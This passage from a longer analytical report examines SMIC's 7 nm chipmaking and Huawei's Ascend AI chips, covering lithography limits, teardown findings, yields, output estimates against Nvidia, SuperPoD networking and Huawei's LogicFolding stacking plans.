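The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide an angle of light the lens can collect, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can lower by improving the process, though in practice not much below 0.28. The best non-EUV machines use 193 nm light and reach an NA of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Their limit is therefore a half-pitch of about 40 nm, or 80 nm from one line to the next. The finest metal lines on a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart, half that distance.

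Engineers get round the limit by building up the pattern in stages. They can split a dense pattern into two sparser ones, print and etch the first, then print and etch the second in the gaps. They can also print a set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two narrow lines for each one printed, or four if they repeat the process.

TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018, including a Kirin processor for Huawei, so the method was known to work. The question for SMIC was how much it would cost. Each extra pass needs more masks (the stencils for the pattern) and more machine time, and the passes have to line up to within a few nanometres. Extra steps also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. If each critical step left 99% of chips intact, for example, 82% would survive 20 steps but only 55% would survive 60. EUV can print many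 of these layers in a single exposure, which is why TSMC moved to it.

### What the teardowns found

The first public proof that SMIC could make 7 nm chips came in July 2022, when TechInsights, the Canadian firm that later took apart Huawei's laptop, reported that SMIC had used a 7 nm process to make the processor in a bitcoin-mining machine. The firm said the product had been on sale since July 2021, which fits the timetable in Liang's letter. It thought the process looked like a close copy of TSMC's. A mining chip is a modest test of a process because it is small, repeats the same simple circuit many times and needs little memory.

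On August 29, 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without saying who had made its processor. TechInsights opened the phone within days and identified the chip, the Kirin 9000S, as made by SMIC on an improved 7 nm process called N+2. The chip was a much harder test for SMIC because it was a full smartphone processor of about 107 square millimetres, and Huawei sold it in millions of phones. It was still less advanced than Huawei's last flagship processor from TSMC, a 5 nm chip released in 2020.

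Progress since then has been slower. TechInsights found N+2 again in Huawei's 2024 flagship phones and in a laptop in 2025, despite rumours of 5 nm chips each time. In December 2025 it confirmed that the Kirin 9030 chip in the Mate 80 series uses a new process, N+3. N+3 packs transistors more tightly than N+2, but TechInsights judged it well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

Most of what Liang claimed about 7 nm has therefore held up, although he exaggerated how unusual the pace was. TSMC went from 28 nm to 7 nm in less than seven years with no one to follow, whereas Liang's team was repeating steps TSMC had already taken, some of them with his help. He was also right about the obstacle to 5 nm. Five years after he wrote that 5 nm was waiting for EUV, SMIC had still not matched its rivals' 5 nm chips.

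### Yield and capacity

A teardown can establish who made a chip and how small its features are, but not how many other chips on the same wafer failed, and SMIC does not publish yields. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that SMIC's yield on its most advanced lines was less than a third of TSMC's and that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more. The report relied on unnamed people in the industry and is now almost three years old. Yields usually improve as a factory gains experience, so these figures are a poor guide to 2026.

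A yield estimate for one chip is also a poor guide to the yield of another. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a chip the size of the Kirin 9000S would have a yield of about 59%, while a processor six times as large would have a yield of about 4% on the same line. Manufacturers can save many large chips by switching off the faulty parts, but a process that works well enough for phone chips may still be poorly suited to AI chips.

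SMIC's 7 nm capacity is just as uncertain. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told Congress in September 2023 that she had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". Huawei's phone sales soon made that position hard to defend. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026 and that Huawei was the largest customer for it. SMIC's own capacity figure, about 1.12 million wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026, covers every node and is counted in 8-inch equivalents. It equals just under 500,000 12-inch wafers, the size used for advanced chips. Even 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, a large operation, would be only about a tenth of that.

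### What Zhao tells investors

Zhao is informative on most subjects. He gives revenue by region and product type, explains price changes, and forecasts the next quarter. The results he has presented recently are strong.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin | Utilisation | Net profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 9.33 | 21.0% | 93.5% | 685 |
| Third quarter 2025 | 2.38 | 22.0% | 95.8% | 192 |
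| Second quarter 2026 | 3.01 | 25.3% | 93.7% | 479 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 3.19 | 29.9% | 97.3% | 428 |

Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) links the jump to demand from AI, but $194 million of the profit came from SMIC's share of the results of associated companies, mainly investment funds, rather than from its own business. Operating profit then rose by a third in the third quarter compared with the second. Zhao expects revenue of more than $12 billion for 2026, the technology news site IT之家 reports. He also warned that late equipment deliveries could disrupt this year's capital spending, though not the planned expansion.

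Utilisation is the figure most likely to mislead readers about SMIC's 7 nm chips. SMIC divides the wafers it produces by the wafers it could produce, so a wafer counts in full even if most of the chips on it are faulty. A rate of 97.3% shows the factories are busy, but it is compatible with almost any yield.

In August Zhao credited growth in China partly to "the return of overseas orders". He seems to have meant Chinese customers moving orders home from foundries abroad, a shift described in SMIC's filings, rather than foreign customers coming back. The regional figures fit that reading. Customers in the Americas accounted for 12.7% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 8.7% a year later, and revenue from them fell by about 15% in dollars. China's share reached 90.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

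SMIC discloses little about its advanced nodes. It stopped publishing revenue by node in 2022. Its interim report for 2026 lists seven research projects, none finer than 28 nm, although the company's best-known engineer has worked on much finer nodes for years. Its five sales categories are smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industry and cars. There is no category for servers or AI processors, so any revenue from making such chips for Huawei must be included in one of these five. Smartphone chips fell from 21.5% to 14.3% of wafer revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that Huawei's Kirin processors are not driving SMIC's growth.

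In November Zhao attributed the quarter's unexpectedly strong sales to AI-related products, meaning power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) mentions 7 nm and Huawei only in comments by an outside analyst. Zhao's explanation may well be true, since AI servers need large numbers of such chips and SMIC makes them on older nodes. But it leaves out SMIC's 7 nm production, the part of the business that matters most to Huawei and Washington.

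SMIC has a good legal reason to keep quiet. The 2020 rules that stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei also apply to SMIC, so publicly saying it made the Kirin 9000S could give regulators evidence against it. In March 2024 a member of Congress asked Alan Estevez, then the official in charge of export controls, whether SMIC had broken the rules by making the chip, and he answered "potentially". Commercial confidentiality is another reason, as foundries seldom discuss individual customers. Because SMIC doesn't comment, outsiders have to work out its most advanced output from dismantled phones and anonymous sources.

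In November, Zhao spoke to investors about the market that Huawei's AI chips depend on. He said that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028, and that computing chips may remain scarce after that.

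## What Huawei's leaders claim for Ascend AI chips, and what outside estimates show

Huawei's Ascend processors are used for training AI models and for inference, which means running the trained models. Eric Xu announced the line in October 2018. Its first large chip, the Ascend 910, followed in 2019 and was, by Huawei's figures, about twice as fast as Nvidia's best chip of the time. TSMC made it on a 7 nm process, so the 2020 rules cut off the supply of Ascend chips along with Kirin chips.

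Huawei moved production to SMIC with a redesigned chip, the 910B, and later joined two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package to make the 910C, its main AI chip in 2025. But SMIC did not make all of the silicon. In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die inside a 910B. The die had apparently reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer and TSMC customer. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but TSMC stopped supplying the company. Epoch AI estimates the purchases at about $500 million of 7 nm wafers, and reports that a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Ascend's growth up to 2025 is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories could make on their own.

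### "A generation behind"

In June 2025 Ren Zhengfei told *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements. He said that Huawei's single chips were still a generation behind American ones, but that the company could make up for this with mathematics and by linking chips in clusters, and that the results were good enough for practical use.

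Ren compared individual chips, then systems built from many of them, but left out how much computing power Huawei can produce in a year. That matters at least as much to a country short of chips. Huawei's executives usually advertise the system, while their critics cite the single chip or the yearly output, so the two sides are often arguing about different measures.

Ren was a little generous about Huawei's single chips. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C has about 80% of the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the usual point of comparison, which began shipping in 2022. By June 2025, Nvidia was already selling Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

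### The roadmap and what has shipped

Xu gave dates for the next three generations in a keynote that September, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). He gave the chips' speed in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of calculations per second, using 8-bit numbers. A SuperPoD is Huawei's name for thousands of Ascend chips linked to work as one computer.

| Product | Promised in September 2025 | Computing power (8-bit PFLOPS) | Position in early December 2026 |
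|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter 2026 | 1 | In volume production on time |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter 2026 | 1 | In service by November |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Fourth quarter 2026 | about 8,000 | In commercial use, according to Huawei |
| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter 2027 | 2 | Moved up to the first and third quarters of 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter 2028 | 4 | Still due in 2028 |

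Huawei has kept its dates so far. On September 17, 2026, David Wang said that development of the 960 had gone faster than expected, and that the 960DT would be ready three quarters early and the 960PR one quarter early (DoNews, 2026). The 960 should roughly match the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, more than four years after the H100 began shipping. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of Huawei's numbers still need to be confirmed by a datasheet.

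Huawei's claims about its SuperPoDs are harder to check. Wang said the Atlas 950 was already in commercial use at scale, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that he named no customers and did not break down the shipments. Xu had promised up to 8,192 chips in one system, but Huawei could truthfully report Atlas 950 sales without having installed one that large.

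The 950 chips also differ from what Xu described, mainly in their memory. An AI model reads a huge amount of stored data for every word it produces, so a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, shortens the wait. Xu said both versions of the 950 would have HBM designed by Huawei. The 950PR would handle reading prompts, which needs less memory speed, and the 950DT would handle training and writing answers.

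Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory is probably not HBM. It delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the rate of the older 910C, and in a picture said to show the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. Xu promised 144 gigabytes of memory for the 950DT, but Epoch AI assumes that those shipping in 2026 have 96. Huawei also cut the main silicon from two dies of about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to two of about 400, probably because smaller dies suit SMIC's yields. By Epoch AI's measure, the new chip therefore has less computing power than the 910C, and about half as much as an H100. These choices were sensible for a company short of good memory and silicon, but they make the on-time launch less impressive.

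### How a SuperPoD makes up for weaker chips

If an Ascend 950 has half the computing power of an H100, 8,192 of them would in theory match about 4,100 H100s. In practice they match fewer, because chips working on one model must constantly exchange results and sit idle until those results arrive.

Xu used the size of the system to claim a lead over Nvidia. He said the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's coming NVL144 rack and 6.7 times the computing power. But Nvidia was counting dies, and each of its chips contains two, so the rack holds 72 chips and Huawei's system has 114 times as many. By Xu's figures, each Nvidia chip therefore has about 17 times the computing power of a Huawei chip, close to the 17.5-fold gap that Epoch AI expects by 2027. Xu also compared Huawei's system with a single Nvidia rack, though customers can buy several.

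The value of a big system depends on its network. In Nvidia's racks, all 72 chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time, but the speed drops ninefold once data leaves the rack. Huawei extends the fast network much further. Its 384-chip system, introduced in 2025, let every chip communicate at full speed. That is no longer possible with 8,192 chips, so Huawei arranges them in levels, with 64 to a rack, 16 racks to a group and eight groups to a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips have short, direct links, but traffic between distant ones passes through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but does not publish how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other, which would be a better guide to overall performance.

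Many of the largest models suit this arrangement well because they consist of hundreds of "experts", small networks of which only a few process any given word. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are tiny. Software that keeps most of the traffic local could make the SuperPoD competitive for these models.

The chips and links also use a lot of power. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that the 384-chip system drew about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, for about 1.7 times the computing power. China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei's customers can tolerate this better than most. Wang's 960 SuperPoD should waste less power because it replaces 48,000 separate optical units with 5,500 placed close to the processors, which he said saves more than 550 kilowatts.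 That is about 134 watts for each of its 4,096 chips, a rough indication of how much power the older design uses to move data.

That system has 4,096 chips and offers about as much computing power as an Atlas 950 with twice as many. Xu had promised a larger version with 15,488 chips, which Huawei does not seem to have dropped, since Shilov (2026) still describes it in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

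Wang's strongest claim for large systems came from a simulation by one of Huawei's laboratories. He said communication takes over 40% of training time in clusters of ordinary servers, and that a 100,000-chip cluster would use its chips 2.75 times as efficiently if it were built from 4,000-chip SuperPoDs instead of eight-chip servers. If communication took 40% of the time, removing all of it would make training only 1.67 times as fast. The simulation must have started from a worse case or counted other savings, and results from a working cluster would be more convincing.

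### Software and real use

Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, which has had nearly two decades to mature. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much harder to work with. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia.

Xu promised to open CANN's code by the end of 2025, and Huawei (2026) described the job as finished in March. Wang said in September that developers had trained more than 40 models on Ascend from the start, and that outsiders now made up 61% of CANN's developers. But CANN has only about 5,200 monthly active developers. DeepSeek may help more than any of Huawei's own measures. It has released software that lets programmers use the same Python code on Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026).

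Ascend chips have already proved capable of inference. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It also plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). However, frontier Chinese labs still train largely on Nvidia chips, and ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) cites analysts who say much the same. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, and one faulty connection can delay the rest.

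Guo Ping told new recruits in September that Huawei's goal in computing was to become Nvidia (Zhou, *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*, 2026). For now, Huawei is selling mostly in China. A cluster of Ascend 950DT chips for foreign customers began operating in November, but it is in southern China and cost only about $150 million (ServerNews, *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, 2026). Serving foreign customers from China lets Huawei sell computing power without exporting scarce chips.

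### How much computing power Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip output from the memory available to the company, because memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. For each type of chip, Epoch AI considers which memory would fit and how much of it Huawei could get in 2026.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese-made memory, slower than HBM |
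| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Measured by computing power, Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to about 23 million. Huawei's output by this measure is under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

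Smuggling is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result highly speculative. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied to it, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Measured instead by memory speed, which often limits inference, output from Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

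Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, far fewer than Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. Kessler may have counted only what Chinese factories could make, while Epoch AI also counts chips that used TSMC dies. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

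Xu told reporters in September that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the sales Huawei could count. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible because Nvidia sells very little there, and it does not conflict with Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's H200 shipments to China under American licences brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or under $900 million. Xu's count presumably leaves out smuggled Nvidia chips.

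Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, which suggests a severe shortage. It blamed tight supplies of components. DeepSeek's planned order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. 虎嗅网 reports that Xu expects the global shortage of AI chips to last until about 2029, and longer in China.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. It made that forecast before Wang brought the 960 forward, but the earlier date will add little to Huawei's total output of computing power as long as HBM is the bottleneck. The 960DT has twice the computing power of the 950DT and 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is twice the 144 gigabytes Xu promised for the 950DT and three times the 96 that Epoch AI thinks that chip has, so the 960DT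 provides no more computing power per gigabyte, and perhaps less.

Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, gives less weight to comparisons of single chips because he argues that better packaging, networks and software are narrowing the effective gap. He may be right about systems, but better networks would not end the shortage of chips.

### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

In May 2026, He Tingbo, who had called HiSilicon's backup chips "spare tires" in 2019, proposed a longer-term answer, which she called the "Tau scaling law." It measures progress by how long a system takes to compute and move data, rather than by transistor size, the industry's traditional measure. (Engineers use the Greek letter tau, τ, for the delay in a circuit.) It is a design strategy rather than a law, and a convenient one for a company that cannot buy EUV machines. But the reasoning is sound, since users care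 about how soon a job finishes, not transistor size.

LogicFolding is the part of the plan that concerns the chip itself. Huawei splits a processor's logic between two dies and bonds them face to face, joining tiny copper pads directly so that signals can hop between layers. This puts more transistors above each square millimetre and shortens the wires. For a plain wire, the delay grows roughly with the square of its length:

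τ ≈ ½ × r × c × L²

Here r and c are the wire's resistance and capacitance per unit length, and L is its length. Folding a square block of circuits into two layers makes each side about 30% shorter, which would halve the delay along a wire that crosses it. The gain is smaller in practice because designers already use amplifiers to break long wires into short stretches, and because transistors cause much of the delay.

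Huawei aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031 without EUV, a density it equates with a 1.4 nm process. The figure counts the transistors in every stacked layer but the area of only one. Each transistor would still be of the 5 to 7 nm class and use as much power as that class does, and all the layers would have to shed their heat through the same small surface. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's next process will fit about 137 million transistors per square millimetre, so reaching 400 million would take almost three full layers.

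The other objection is yield, since a stack needs two good dies and larger dies are more likely to have defects. In Epoch AI's example, pairing dies at random produces a good stack about half the time for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip but only about 1% of the time for an 800-square-millimetre chip, not counting bonding failures. Testing dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid much of that loss, but it is slower than bonding whole wafers.

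Huawei is therefore starting with phones. It reports that partial folding raised the density of its 2026 Kirin chip by 54% and cut power use by 41%, but raised top speed by only 13%. The new Kirin 9050 is already on sale in the Mate 90 Pro Max, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). No independent teardown appears to have confirmed the gains. A phone chip also draws only about 10 watts, while an Ascend chip draws hundreds.

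The first folded Ascend is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic on a 1.6 nm process. Huawei would therefore still be behind in a technique it hopes will help it catch up. Its advantages include Chinese firms' strength in packaging, which Chiang Shang-yi wanted SMIC to pursue in 2020. Most of the bonding machines are also free of US controls, but some of the tools Huawei would need to improve yields and add a third layer are not.

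### The factory network

Richard Yu has conceded that China's advanced factories cannot make enough chips for both phones and AI. Huawei has reportedly been trying for years to add more factories. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, had warned that Huawei was building a secret network of chip plants under other companies' names. The association said Huawei had bought at least two plants and was building at least three more, with an estimated $30 billion in state support.

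In 2025 the *Financial Times* used satellite images to identify three related sites in Shenzhen. It reported that Huawei ran one, intended to make 7 nm phone and Ascend chips, and that the other two belonged to SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines, and SwaySure, which makes memory. The city government backs both companies. Huawei denied links to them, but people familiar with the projects told the newspaper that Huawei had helped the companies with money, staff and technology.

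Separate names are useful because a company that is not on the Entity List can buy American machines more easily. Commerce added SiCarrier and SwaySure to the list in December 2024. SwaySure may matter to Ascend sooner than SiCarrier, because Epoch AI expects it to be among the Chinese firms making significant amounts of HBM by 2030.

The most ambitious project is a Chinese extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers, and that Huawei was coordinating the companies and state institutes involved. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.
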